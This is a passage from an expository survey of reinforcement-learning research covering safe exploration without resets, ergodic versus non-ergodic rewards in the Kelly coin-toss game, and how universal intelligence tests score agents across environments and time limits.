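The agent must also be able to tell which route home is safe. Suppose a rover must return by either the northern or the southern pass. One is blocked, but the rover doesn't know which. Both possible maps have a safe route, but if a wrong choice is fatal, the rover gets home only half the time.

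Averaging the maps is also misleading because it treats repeated attempts at a gate as independent. If a gate is equally likely to be always open or always locked, the average map contains a gate that opens on half of all attempts. A rover that planned with this map would expect to get through eventually by trying repeatedly, but its true chance is 50% however many times it tries.

Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that they can check efficiently. Their algorithm first finds the best policy for getting back from every state, with a penalty for uncertainty about the map. It then looks for the most informative exploration policy that keeps the estimated chance of getting back above δ. The stricter condition may rule out some safe policies, but the rover's exploration remains δ-safe as long as its beliefs about the terrain are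 sound.

The method was tested in a simulation based on height data from a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of no more than 5 degrees, so it could get permanently stuck in a crater. It had 15,000 steps and no resets. Its score was the reduction in entropy, which is how much uncertainty about the terrain it removed.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in entropy |
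|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| none (ordinary exploration) | 3,214 |

The ordinary explorer, which had no safety requirement, soon got stuck in a crater and learned least. A rover that used the average map and required a 0.98 chance of being able to return did just as badly. Compared with having no safety requirement, safety therefore did not reduce exploration here, contrary to the usual expectation. There was still a trade-off among the safe rovers, since the one that learned most could have had up to a 30% chance of being unable to return.

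These figures come from one area, and the paper gives no error bars for them. Tests in random grid worlds, with up to 1,000 runs per grid size, support the main result, as adding the safety constraint also increased the share of the map that the agent explored there. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) offers similar guarantees with less computation for deterministic environments, starting from a set of places already known to be safe.

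### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Both of these methods need a model with a manageable number of states. For general environments, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. It either takes the action it currently believes is best or lets a mentor choose. The more it expects to learn from the mentor's actions, the more likely it is to defer. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of deferring approaches zero.

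In the limit, Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor would from the same position, and possibly more. This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, but it doesn't require the agent to try everything, and the mentor has to be careful but not necessarily skilled.

Cohen and colleagues compared Mentee with Inq and two weakly optimal agents in a ten-by-ten grid without resets. Some cells gave a reward of 1 with 75% probability, and each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, the other three agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee had a higher average reward than all three and than its mentor, and it deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

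The comparison favours Mentee because only Mentee could get help from someone who knew where the traps were. It shows that a little outside knowledge can replace a lot of dangerous exploration, not that Mentee is the better learner. Mentee's safety is also not guaranteed, since it can still enter a trap if it wrongly predicts that the trap offers the most reward.

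## When does the expected return misdescribe a single long run?

The delivery robot's expected reward per trip was a poor guide to its long-run reward because a destroyed robot makes no more trips. The expected return can be just as poor a guide when nothing is destroyed but each gain or loss is a percentage of what the agent already has, as with investments or a growing population of bacteria.

### Two definitions of an ergodic reward process

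Baumann and colleagues compare two averages. The first is the expected reward at step t, E[r_t], which averages over many trajectories. The second is the time average, the long-run reward per step along a single trajectory.

A reward process is ergodic if, with probability 1, the time average equals E[r_t] for every t. It is asymptotically ergodic if, with probability 1, E[r_t] approaches the time average as t grows.

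The machine that jams and clears, from the discussion of ergodic MDPs, shows the difference. It earns 3 per step while running, and its time-average reward is 2. If it starts out running, its expected reward is 3 at first, then 2.4, then 2.16, and so on towards 2, so its rewards are asymptotically ergodic. If it starts out running with probability 2/3, the fraction of time it runs in the long run, its expected reward is 2 at every step and its rewards are fully ergodic.

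Baumann and colleagues prove a theorem for each definition. Both apply to a fixed policy in an environment with finitely many states, unchanging transition probabilities, and rewards that depend only on the latest transition.

- If the policy's Markov chain is ergodic and the starting state follows the chain's long-run distribution, the rewards are ergodic.
- If the chain is aperiodic and has a single recurrent set, the rewards are asymptotically ergodic from any starting state.

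In the first case, the state distribution never changes, so the expected reward is ρ at every step. The time average is also ρ on almost every trajectory, by the law of large numbers for Markov chains. In the second case, the state distribution converges to the long-run distribution from any starting state, so the expected reward converges to ρ.

The second theorem requires aperiodicity. If a robot starts in room x, switches between x and one other room at every step, and gets a reward of 1 in x and 0 in the other room, its expected reward alternates between 1 and 0 forever, while its time average converges to 1/2.

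The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so rewards can be ergodic when the chain is not. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that stays in its starting state forever and receives a reward of 1 at every step. The chain is not ergodic, because the agent's state always depends on where it started, but both averages are 1.

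The same paper offers a second example, meant to show the reverse. An agent moves between two states with probability 1/2 at each step and receives +1 in one and −1 in the other. The paper concludes that the rewards are not ergodic because the return is a random walk with unbounded variance. This appears to be a mistake. After 10,000 steps the return has a standard deviation of about 100, so the time average, which is the return divided by 10,000, has a standard deviation of about 0.01, and this keeps shrinking towards 0 as the run continues. The rewards are therefore ergodic, as the first theorem of the 2026 paper requires, even though the return does not converge.

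An ergodic chain can have non-ergodic rewards only if the rewards depend on more than the latest transition. The coin-toss game from Ole Peters's work on economics is an example.

### The coin-toss game

An agent starts with a wealth of 100. In each round it stakes a fraction α of its wealth on a fair coin. Heads adds 50% of the stake and tails takes away 40%, so the agent gains 5% of its stake on average. The reward is the change in wealth.

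Suppose an agent starts with 100 and stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin, which multiplies its wealth by 1.5 on heads and 0.6 on tails. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their mean is 110.25, which is 5% growth per round, but three of the four are below 100. Over many rounds, about half the tosses are heads. Each pair of one head and one tail multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so typical wealth shrinks by a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round. To finish ahead, the agent needs heads on more than 55.7% of tosses.

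| Rounds | Chance of finishing above 100 | Median wealth | Expected wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 90 | 110 |
| 10 | 38% | 59 | 163 |
| 100 | 14% | 0.52 | 13,150 |
| 1,000 | 0.014% | 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ | 1.5 × 10²³ |

Both columns on the right are correct. The expected wealth is high because wealth grows enormously in a few trajectories. In the 100-round game, more than half of the expected wealth comes from trajectories with at least 71 heads, which occur about once in 62,000 games.

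The coin is an ergodic chain, but the rewards are not ergodic. The expected reward starts at 5 and grows by 5% per round, while the time average of the rewards on a single trajectory goes to 0. Adding wealth to the state makes the reward Markov, but wealth can take infinitely many values and its distribution never becomes stationary, so neither theorem applies.

Baumann and colleagues generalise this point by comparing two tasks. When a controller keeps the water in a tank near a set level, the state settles. When a robot should travel as far as possible, its distance keeps growing. A state that never settles can suggest that the rewards are non-ergodic, but does not prove it. For example, if the robot moves one metre per step and earns 1 for each metre, its rewards are ergodic even though its position never settles. Baumann and colleagues also consider environments whose transition probabilities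 change over time, and groups of agents that all keep learning, which changes the environment for each agent.

### The growth-optimal stake

For a general stake, one head and one tail multiply wealth by (1 + 0.5α)(1 − 0.4α), so

typical growth per round = √(1 + 0.1α − 0.2α²)

This is highest when 0.1 = 0.4α, so α = 0.25. The rule for finding such a stake is the Kelly criterion, named after John Kelly, who published it in 1956. The last column of the table assumes 1,000 rounds.

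| Stake | Expected growth per round | Typical growth per round | Median final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 25% | 1.0125 | 1.0062 | 49,800 |
| 50% | 1.025 | 1 | 100 |
| 75% | 1.0375 | 0.981 | 0.0000005 |
| 100% | 1.05 | 0.949 | 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ |

Expected growth rises with the stake, but typical growth starts to fall once the stake passes 25%. Above 50%, the typical agent loses money even though its expected return is positive.

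For the 25% stake, the 2023 paper gives the expected return after T rounds as 100 × 1.006^T, but that is the formula for median wealth. Expected wealth grows by 1.25% per round and reaches about 25 million after 1,000 rounds, roughly 500 times the median.

If the agent stakes everything each round, the logarithm of its wealth changes by +0.405 or −0.511, however rich it is. These changes are independent and identically distributed, so their average along one trajectory converges to their expected value, −0.053, which corresponds to the typical growth factor of 0.949 per round. The changes in log wealth are therefore ergodic, although the changes in wealth are not.

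A function with this effect is called an ergodicity transformation. An agent that maximises the expected change in the transformed return also maximises the long-run growth of a single trajectory. This objective has the same form as rewarding each step with the change in utility, where the utility function here is the logarithm.

### What a standard algorithm learns

In the 2023 paper, Baumann and colleagues trained PPO on the game for 100,000 episodes, with the stake as its action. They then ran the trained policy 100 times, each time for 1,000 rounds with a starting wealth of 100. They repeated this with changes in log wealth as the reward, and again with a transformation estimated from data. The last row is a calculation for comparison.

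| Training reward | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in log wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in estimated transformation | 17,517 | 956,884 |
| None, constant stake of 25% | 49,800 | 25 million (expected) |

With plain rewards, PPO did not stake everything, but the typical agent still lost nearly all its wealth. PPO also had the lowest mean, even though it was trained to maximise the mean. Baumann and colleagues explain that PPO learned to value risky stakes from a few very large wins during training, but 100 test runs were too few to include such wins. When they ran the same policy a million times, the mean rose to about 48,010.

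They note that this is higher than the 15,883 of the agent trained on log wealth, but that agent's mean came from 100 runs, not a million. A mean over 100 runs tends to miss the rare large wins of either policy, so a million runs of the log-wealth policy might also have given a much higher figure. The agent with the estimated transformation had a mean above 48,010 over only 100 runs. The experiment is good evidence that plain rewards ruined the typical agent, but it does not establish that they led to higher expected wealth.

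The order of the second and third rows is uncertain too. Even for a constant stake of 25%, the median of 100 runs can easily be off by a factor of two. Baumann and colleagues report that the numbers differ between training runs while the overall pattern stays the same. They also report that agents with transformed rewards sometimes get stuck at a stake of zero.

With exponential utility, the risk-averse versions consistently learned to stake nothing, and the risk-seeking versions produced numbers too large for the computer to represent. Exponential utility suits this game badly because it calls for staking a fixed amount regardless of wealth, rather than a fixed share of it.

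### Why average reward does not help

Average-reward methods are meant for one long run, but they don't solve this problem because they take the expected value first and then let time go to infinity. The order would not matter in an ergodic process, but it does here. After 100 rounds, the expected reward per round is about 130 for an agent that stakes everything and 2.5 for one that stakes 25%, and the gap keeps widening, so an average-reward agent would stake everything.

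Reversing the order is not enough by itself to rank the stakes. An agent that stakes everything loses at most 100 in total, so the time average of its rewards is 0, the same as for an agent that never plays. For any stake between 0 and 50%, the time average is infinite, so it cannot be used to rank a stake of 10% against one of 25%, but the growth rate can.

Discounting doesn't change the preference either. With γ = 0.9, the expected discounted return is 91 for staking everything and 14 for staking 25%. Baumann and colleagues list the treatment of the discount factor in non-ergodic problems as an open question.

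### Estimating the transformation from data

The logarithm works for the coin toss because the rules are known. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to find a suitable transformation itself. The method of the 2023 paper looks for a function h that makes the changes in the transformed return equally variable at every level of return:

h(x) = ∫ du / √v(u), with u running up to x

where v(u) is the variance of the next change when the return is u. For an agent that stakes everything, the next change is +0.5u or −0.4u, which has a standard deviation of 0.45u. The integral of 1/(0.45u) is a multiple of ln x, so the method recovers the logarithm. If the changes had the same spread at every level, h would be a straight line and the agent would go on maximising its ordinary return.

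The algorithm records one trajectory, plots the logarithm of each squared change against the current return, fits a smooth curve and integrates to get the transformation. It uses squared changes in place of the variance because the average change may depend on the return. In the coin-toss game, one trajectory in which the agent stakes everything is enough, because the logarithm is the right transformation for every stake.

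Baumann and colleagues also built the transformation into REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that updates its policy after each complete episode. They tested it on two standard control tasks, changing the physics between training and testing. In Cart-Pole, where a moving cart balances a pole, they doubled the pole's length and let test episodes run for 200 steps instead of 100. In Reacher, where a two-part arm tracks a target, they made one link 50% longer. Over five runs, the transformed version did slightly better than ordinary REINFORCE in Cart-Pole. In Reacher, it handled the longer link, while ordinary REINFORCE ended close to the lowest possible reward.

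Neither task has compounding rewards, so these tests measure robustness to changed conditions more than growth. The transformation may have helped simply by making the rewards easier to learn from, which the paper suggests as a possible further benefit.

The method works only with algorithms that collect a whole trajectory before updating. It also treats the transformation as a function of the return alone. In a more complicated environment, the right transformation might depend on the agent's state and actions and change as the policy changes.

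### Adding the growth rate to the objective

Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, avoid the transformation by adding the growth rate to the usual objective:

(1 − λ) · (expected discounted return) + λ · (long-run growth rate)

The weight λ ranges from 0, which gives ordinary reinforcement learning, to 1. They prove that the corresponding Bellman update is a contraction if the growth rate is known. When rewards compound, this rate is the geometric mean of the growth factors, which for the all-in coin toss is the √(1.5 × 0.6) used above.

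The practical algorithm replaces the unknown growth rate with an estimate. It adds up the last N rewards, takes the Nth root of the sum's absolute value and restores the sign. This handles negative rewards, but it is not a geometric mean. If an agent's wealth goes from 100 to 150 and then to 90, its rewards are 50 and −60, so with N = 2 the estimate is −√10, or about −3.2. If its wealth goes from 10,000 to 15,000 and then to 9,000, the estimate is about −32, although the growth rate is the same. The estimate has the right sign, but it mainly shrinks large sums relative to small ones.

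Sheng and Baumann compared the algorithm with multi-step Q-learning, which is the case λ = 0, over 100 test episodes. Every non-zero λ they tried gave better results in Lunar Lander, and most did in Cart-Pole. The mean rose along with the median, so the agents did not sacrifice expected return for reliability. According to the paper, though, the Lunar Lander baseline used overlapping windows of data while the new method used separate ones, so the growth term may not explain the whole gain.

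Baumann and colleagues report that the algorithm learned a winning policy for the coin toss with λ = 1. The algorithm currently handles only discrete actions, and both λ and N need tuning.

Both papers test on Cart-Pole. The 2023 paper counts it as non-ergodic because the episode ends when the pole falls, while Sheng and Baumann describe its rewards as relatively ergodic. Without a way to measure how far a benchmark departs from ergodicity, it is hard to tell whether a method improves results there by solving the problem that motivated it. The 2026 paper lists developing such a measure among the open problems.

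### Training on repeated decisions

The third approach keeps the reward and the objective but changes the training episodes. In *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026) first used a choice between two actions. The safe action multiplies wealth by 1.2, and the risky one halves it with probability p and doubles it otherwise.

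An agent that maximizes expected wealth should switch to the safe action once p exceeds 0.53, while one that maximizes the growth rate should switch once p exceeds 0.37. At p = 0.45, for example, the risky action multiplies expected wealth by 1.325 but typical wealth by only 1.07.

Verbruggen and colleagues trained 40 agents at each value of p with a deep Q-network, a version of Q-learning that stores its values in a neural network. When each training episode had one decision, the agents switched close to the point predicted by expected value. When an episode repeated the decision several times, with wealth carried over, the switch moved towards the point predicted by growth.

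In a second experiment, agents chose what share of their wealth to invest in an asset that either triples the investment or cuts it to a fifth. If the probability of tripling is one half, the Kelly stake is 37.5%, while an agent that maximises expected wealth invests everything. Agents trained on single rounds followed the expected-value rule, while those trained on episodes of up to 20 rounds came close to the Kelly stake. A single agent that had to learn the right stake for every probability also moved towards the Kelly rule, but its training took longer and was less stable.

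These results are harder to interpret than they look, because the training reward in the second experiment is still the gain in wealth. Investing everything maximizes the expected gain over 20 rounds, just as it does over one. If the odds are even, it multiplies expected wealth by about 12,000. But 64% of that expected wealth comes from trajectories with at least 19 wins, which happen about once in 50,000 episodes. An agent that invested everything in each of its 100,000 training episodes would see about two such trajectories.

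Verbruggen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents mostly experience typical outcomes. The method thus relies on the agent rarely seeing the outcomes that make the risky policy optimal for its objective. An agent with far more experience, or one that could calculate the expected value, might go back to investing everything. Transformed rewards avoid this weakness because they change which policy is optimal.

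All three methods have been tried only on small problems, as the 2026 paper concedes.

### Is growth just a logarithmic utility?

The coin toss is also part of a long argument between Peters and many economists. In *The ergodicity problem in economics*, Peters (2019) claimed that expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, assumes ergodicity indiscriminately. His alternative, ergodicity economics, derives the transformation from how wealth changes. It uses no transformation when gains and losses are fixed amounts, and the logarithm when they are percentages of current wealth. Baumann and colleagues add that this account can apply to machines because it does not rely on psychology.

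The main objection is that economists had already addressed this problem with utility functions. In *The Peters Paradox*, an economist's reply, Farmer points out that economists introduced these functions because people care about risk as well as the average gain, and that the most common example is the logarithm of wealth. In *Ergodicity economics*, Collins calculates the expected log of wealth for a single all-in toss. It is 4.55 if the agent plays and 4.61 if it keeps its 100, so an agent with logarithmic utility declines.

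This objection is arithmetically correct for the coin-toss game. After T rounds, the expected log wealth is its starting value plus T times the expected change per round, so the same 25% stake maximises it whether the game lasts one round or a thousand. An agent with logarithmic utility would therefore choose that stake without considering long runs. Rao (2021), in *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?*, disputes the claim that expected utility theory cannot predict such behaviour, but finds the idea of using the dynamics to determine how curved the utility function should be interesting.

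The two theories can give different answers when the dynamics change. Suppose an agent with a wealth of 100 is offered a bet that is equally likely to leave it with 150 or 60. If the same percentages apply in every later round, betting everything each time has a negative growth rate, so the agent should decline according to ergodicity economics. If every later round instead adds 50 or subtracts 40, and the agent can borrow, its wealth grows by 5 per round on average, so it should accept. An agent that maximizes the expected logarithm of its wealth after the current round declines in both cases, because that round's possible results are the same.

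In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) regard ergodicity economics as traditional growth optimisation with a "new metaphysical justification", and argue that growth-optimal choice is always incompatible with expected utility theory. They think any general theory of decisions under uncertainty has to include psychology, so they find a theory that tries to exclude it unpersuasive.

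Eleven researchers, including Peters and several who developed the reinforcement learning methods above, answered in *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”* (Hulme, Vanhoyweghen et al., 2023). They took Ford and Kay to be saying that the theory works only where no measurable uncertainty remains. They argued that uncertainty is large where the model operates, and cited laboratory experiments in which ergodicity economics and expected utility theory make different predictions. Ford and Kay (2024) responded that the reply misinterprets their paper and leaves their criticism unanswered.

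The coin toss can support both sides on the question of uncertainty. With a stake of 25%, the growth rate becomes certain as the number of rounds goes to infinity. After 1,000 rounds, however, 95% of agents have wealth between about 50 and 50 million, and 4% have less than they started with.

### What the mathematics leaves open

The growth rates in the coin-toss game do not depend on anyone's preferences, and neither does the result that staking 25% maximises typical growth. By the law of large numbers, an agent that stakes 25% will eventually overtake one that stakes everything and stay ahead. Whether an agent should maximise its growth rate, however, depends on what its designer wants.

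*Exploring ergodicity in the context of longtermism*, an online discussion, quotes a thought experiment by critics of Peters in which maximising the growth rate leads to a choice that hardly anybody would make. One process shrinks a person's wealth from $10,000 to half a cent over three rounds. Another gives a 99.9% chance of $10 million and otherwise leaves nothing. The first has the higher growth rate, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and any chance of ending with nothing outweighs every possible gain. Maximising a strict logarithmic utility leads to the same choice, so this is an objection to the logarithm as a goal, whatever theory it comes from.

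Even a designer who cares about growth may prefer a smaller stake. Staking 12.5% instead of 25% gives about three quarters of the maximum growth rate but cuts the chance of being behind after 1,000 rounds from 4% to 0.4%. The agent that stakes 25% is ahead of the one that stakes everything in 62% of ten-round games and 96% of hundred-round games, so the long-run argument is much weaker for short games.

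The expected return is also a sensible aim when many agents share their results. If two agents stake everything on separate coins and split their combined wealth equally after each round, their typical wealth shrinks by only 0.2% per round. With three agents it grows by 1.6%, more than a single agent can achieve with any stake, and with a very large group it approaches the full 5%. An owner who can pool a large fleet's winnings after every round should therefore tell each agent to stake everything, while an owner who wants a single agent's wealth to grow should tell it to stake a quarter.

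## How can agents be scored across many environments in limited time?

An agent that excels in one environment may fail in the next, so a test of general ability has to combine results from many. The best-known proposal comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They describe intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turn this into a score for a policy:

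Υ(policy) = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) · V(policy, μ)

The sum covers every environment that a computer can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the policy's expected total reward in the environment. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine.

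Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that needs 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs 20. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to favour agents that prefer simple explanations. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. In a test dominated by simple environments, an agent that predicts the simple pattern usually scores higher.

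The weights also penalise specialists. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score below a basic program that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation, because it can do nothing outside chess. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe think the weights favour simple environments too heavily. They estimate that about 16 of the simplest environments would carry roughly 95% of the weight, and they doubt that an agent that solves every problem below 20 bits of complexity and none above is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well everywhere.

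Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no program can find the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment.

### How a limit on total reward hides a discount

Legg and Hutter needed a way to compare early and late rewards. In their example, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 at every step. A second agent explores for 80 steps, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1 at every step. After 100 steps the totals are 90 and 36, but the second agent takes the lead after step 640. A discount factor would settle which agent is better, but each one would give a different definition of intelligence, and they wanted only one. They therefore required that no environment give a total reward above 1, which keeps the sum finite without a discount.

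Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the preference for early rewards remains. It is now part of each environment. In several of their examples, the reward available at step k is 2^(−k), so all rewards after step 10 total less than 0.001.

In a similar example from Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, a ball appears at random in one of three cells, and the agent should press the matching button. A correct press is worth 1/2 on the first chance, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third, and so on.

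| Agent | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Always guesses | 0.333 |
| Guesses ten times, then never makes a mistake | 0.334 |
| Knows the rule from the start | 1 |

Learning the task perfectly in ten steps therefore adds less than 0.001 to the score.

Not every environment that meets the limit is this extreme. One could give no reward for a million steps and then a reward of 1. But Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that delaying much of the reward generally takes a longer program, which lowers the environment's weight. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove a related result for a version of the measure with an explicit discount. An agent can get arbitrarily close to the maximum score by following a stored list of the best responses for the first k steps, for a large enough k, and then repeating one action forever.

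Averaging the rewards would give later steps equal weight, but it cannot distinguish agents in the long run if total reward is capped at 1. The average over n steps is then at most 1/n, so it tends to 0 for every agent.

### Four students with half an hour

A practical test also has to end, and agents may work at very different speeds. In *On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time* (2010), Hernández-Orallo imagines four students who receive exercises one at a time for half an hour, without knowing when the test will end.

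| Student | Exercises done | Correct | Correct per exercise | Correct per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 10 | 2/3 | 20 |
| 2 | 42 | 18 | 3/7 | 36 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 4/5 | 8 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 50 | 1/100 | 100 |

Student 4 ranks first by total score and student 3 by average score per exercise. Dividing the total by time does not help, because all four students had the same half hour, so the ranking does not change.

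Student 4 answered at random. A student who guessed at 4,000,000 exercises and got 4,000 right would have an even higher total but an average of only 1/1,000 per exercise. Any score that keeps growing with speed has the same problem, since a fast enough guesser will beat every competent but slower student.

The examiner could fix the number of exercises instead, but without knowing the agent's speed, they couldn't tell whether the test would last milliseconds or years. Fixed time slots would force fast agents to wait. Hernández-Orallo therefore looks for a score that works for any agent speed and test length, and becomes more reliable as the test gets longer. He also wants a random agent that acts at a steady pace to have the same expected score regardless of its speed or when the test ends.

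### Balanced environments

If rewards are never negative, random activity adds to the total. Hernández-Orallo gives the example of a robot with three buttons. The correct button alternates between the first and the second at each step, and pressing it earns a reward of 0.1. A robot that always presses the first button is right half the time. At three presses a second, it earns 4.5 in 30 seconds. A robot that presses at random is right a third of the time, but at ten presses a second it earns 10 in the same period.

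In a balanced environment, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and an agent that acts at random at a constant rate has an expected total of 0 no matter when the test ends. The button task becomes balanced if each wrong press gives a reward of −0.05, because the expected reward of a random press is then ⅓ × 0.1 − ⅔ × 0.05 = 0. The robot that always presses the first button then earns 2.25.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe use a weaker definition, under which the random agent's expected total only has to be 0 in the limit. An environment could then give every agent a reward of 1 at the start and take it back later, so a random agent would look good if the test stopped early. They also explain that a negative reward need not be a punishment. An ape could receive two pieces of fruit as a high reward, one as a middling reward and none as a low one.

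Balance corrects the scores of random agents, but a fast agent that is slightly better than random can still score too high. A robot that is right on 34% of its presses gains 0.001 per press, so at 1,000 presses a second it earns 30 in half a minute, far more than the other robot's 2.25. Averaging the reward per press ranks the two robots correctly, at 0.001 and 0.025.

### Stopping after a lucky start

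The average has a weakness of its own, because an agent can choose when to stop. Suppose every guess gives +1 or −1 with equal odds. An agent guesses quickly until its average is above zero and then does nothing for the rest of the test. Half the time it stops after one guess, with an average of 1. With probability 1/8 it stops after three guesses, with an average of 1/3, and with probability 1/16 after five, with an average of 1/5. Its expected average is

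½ · 1 + ⅛ · ⅓ + 1/16 · 1/5 + … = π/2 − 1 ≈ 0.571

where π is the usual 3.14159. Hernández-Orallo gives 0.58, because he calculates it from a rounded intermediate value of 0.79. The agent needs speed to be reasonably sure of success, but after 10,000 guesses there is only a 0.8% chance that it has never been ahead.

An honest agent that gets 75% of its guesses right and never stops has an average of 0.5, so it ranks below the agent that guesses and stops. Hernández-Orallo proves that in some balanced environments a random agent can have a positive expected average in every test above a certain length, without knowing when the test will end.

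When rewards are never negative, an agent cannot increase the sum of its rewards by stopping, because it only gives up further rewards. Balanced rewards give the agent a reason to stop, because it can lose what it has gained.

### Averaging over a diminishing history

Hernández-Orallo's remedy is to ignore some of the latest rewards if the agent has been idle. If the agent has acted n times, the last time at time t, and the test ends at time T, the score is the average of its first n* rewards, where

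n* = n · t/T, rounded down

An agent that keeps acting keeps t close to T, so nearly all its rewards count. If it stops, n* shrinks as time passes. The table shows an agent that acts once a second, receives rewards of −1, +1 and +1, and then stops because its average is now positive.

| Test ends after | Rewards counted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | −1, +1, +1 | 1/3 |
| 4 seconds | −1, +1 | 0 |
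| 5 seconds | −1 | −1 |
| 10 seconds | none | 0 |

The same thing happens to every agent that stops as soon as its average is positive. Its average was zero or negative at every earlier point, or it would have stopped sooner. The formula drops the last reward, so the score cannot be positive.

Hernández-Orallo proves that in balanced environments, a random agent that eventually stops acting, without knowing when the test will end, cannot keep a positive score as the test length goes to infinity. Hernández-Orallo also proves that if a random agent acts at a constant rate in these environments, its score tends to 0 whatever its stopping rule.

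### Pausing instead of stopping

These theorems do not cover an agent that keeps acting but takes longer and longer pauses. Hernández-Orallo shows that an agent gains by waiting whenever its current score is higher than the score it expects after its next action.

The gain can be large. Suppose an agent's first guess, after one second, is right, and it guesses again after 2, 4, 12, 48 and 240 seconds. If the test ends between 25 and 48 seconds, n* is 1, so only the first reward counts and the score is 1. The same is true if the test ends between 121 and 240 seconds. If the first guess is wrong, the agent can keep guessing at a steady rate, which brings its score close to 0. An agent with no skill therefore has an expected score of about 0.5 if the test ends in either period.

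Hernández-Orallo also proves that no way of timing actions is optimal in every balanced environment. But an agent can still gain from its timing without being optimal in all of them. He concludes that a test must accept timing as part of the agent's behaviour. The table summarises his comparison for balanced environments.

| Property | Sum | Discounted sum | Average per action | Diminishing history |
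|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fast but mediocre agent cannot score well | no | no | yes | yes |
| Early actions count no more than later ones | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The score stays within fixed limits | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Stopping after a lucky start does not pay | no | no | no | yes |
| Clever timing does not pay | no | no | no | no |

He objects to using discounting as the external score, but not to using it inside a learning algorithm. Hutter's theorem that discounted and average values agree in the limit does not help here, because taking the limit discards more and more of the early steps, and a short test may consist almost entirely of those steps.

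### Choosing environments and adapting the test

A balanced environment can still be useless for comparing agents. An environment that always gives a reward of 0 is balanced, and its program is so short that a sample weighted by simplicity would often include it. Legg and Hutter's limit on total reward also allows an environment that gives 1 after the first action, whatever that action is, and nothing afterwards.

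Hernández-Orallo and Dowe exclude such cases by replacing ergodicity with a reward-sensitivity condition, which requires that the agent can always still affect its reward within n steps. They suggest setting n to the number of steps the agent will have in that environment, so that its choices can matter before time runs out, though individual actions may still make no difference.

An environment can meet this condition and still be an easy test, even if its program is long. Suppose only one sequence of 20 choices between two actions leads to the complicated part of the environment. An agent that chooses at random has about a one in a million chance of getting there, so it will almost certainly see only the simple part.

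Hernández-Orallo and Dowe then propose a test that adapts to the agent and can stop at any time:

1. Choose an unused environment of the current complexity, which starts at 1.
2. Let the agent act in it for the current time slot, which starts at one microsecond, and record its average reward with diminishing history.
3. Raise the complexity if the reward was positive and lower it if it was negative, in proportion to the reward.
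4. Make the time slot 50% longer and repeat.

The final score is the mean over all environments used. Starting with short slots makes it possible to measure the agent's speed during the test, and it takes about three seconds in total to reach slots of one second.

The mean still puts slow agents at a disadvantage. In half an hour the test completes 50 environments, of which the first 35 last less than a second each. A person who needs a second to act scores 0 in those 35, so they cannot score above 0.3 overall even with perfect play afterwards. A fast program could score close to 1. After a full day the person's maximum is only about 0.42. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe allow the examiner to start with longer slots if the examiner knows something about the agent. This would reduce the disadvantage, but the test would no longer be the same for everyone.

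### What early trials found

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a version of the measure that runs on an ordinary computer. They generated random programs in a language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction for random numbers, and used each program as an environment. Short programs came up more often, so simpler environments counted for more without separate weights. They discarded programs that took too long to respond.

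They also dropped the limit on total reward, because they could not tell whether a program would respect it. Discounting seemed wasteful because it gives the least weight to the later steps, when the agent has learned the most. They therefore used undiscounted rewards between −100 and 100 over a fixed number of steps. A random bit in each program determined whether to reverse the sign of its rewards. This gives random agents an expected score of 0 over the whole sample, although their expected score in an individual environment may not be 0.

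In episodes of 100,000 steps, the agents finished in the order the researchers expected. Random play scored lowest, followed by an agent that only tracked the average reward of each action, then three Q-learning-type algorithms. MC-AIXI, which learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan, scored highest. In shorter episodes with the same environments and rewards, the other agents kept their order but MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its model takes longer to learn.

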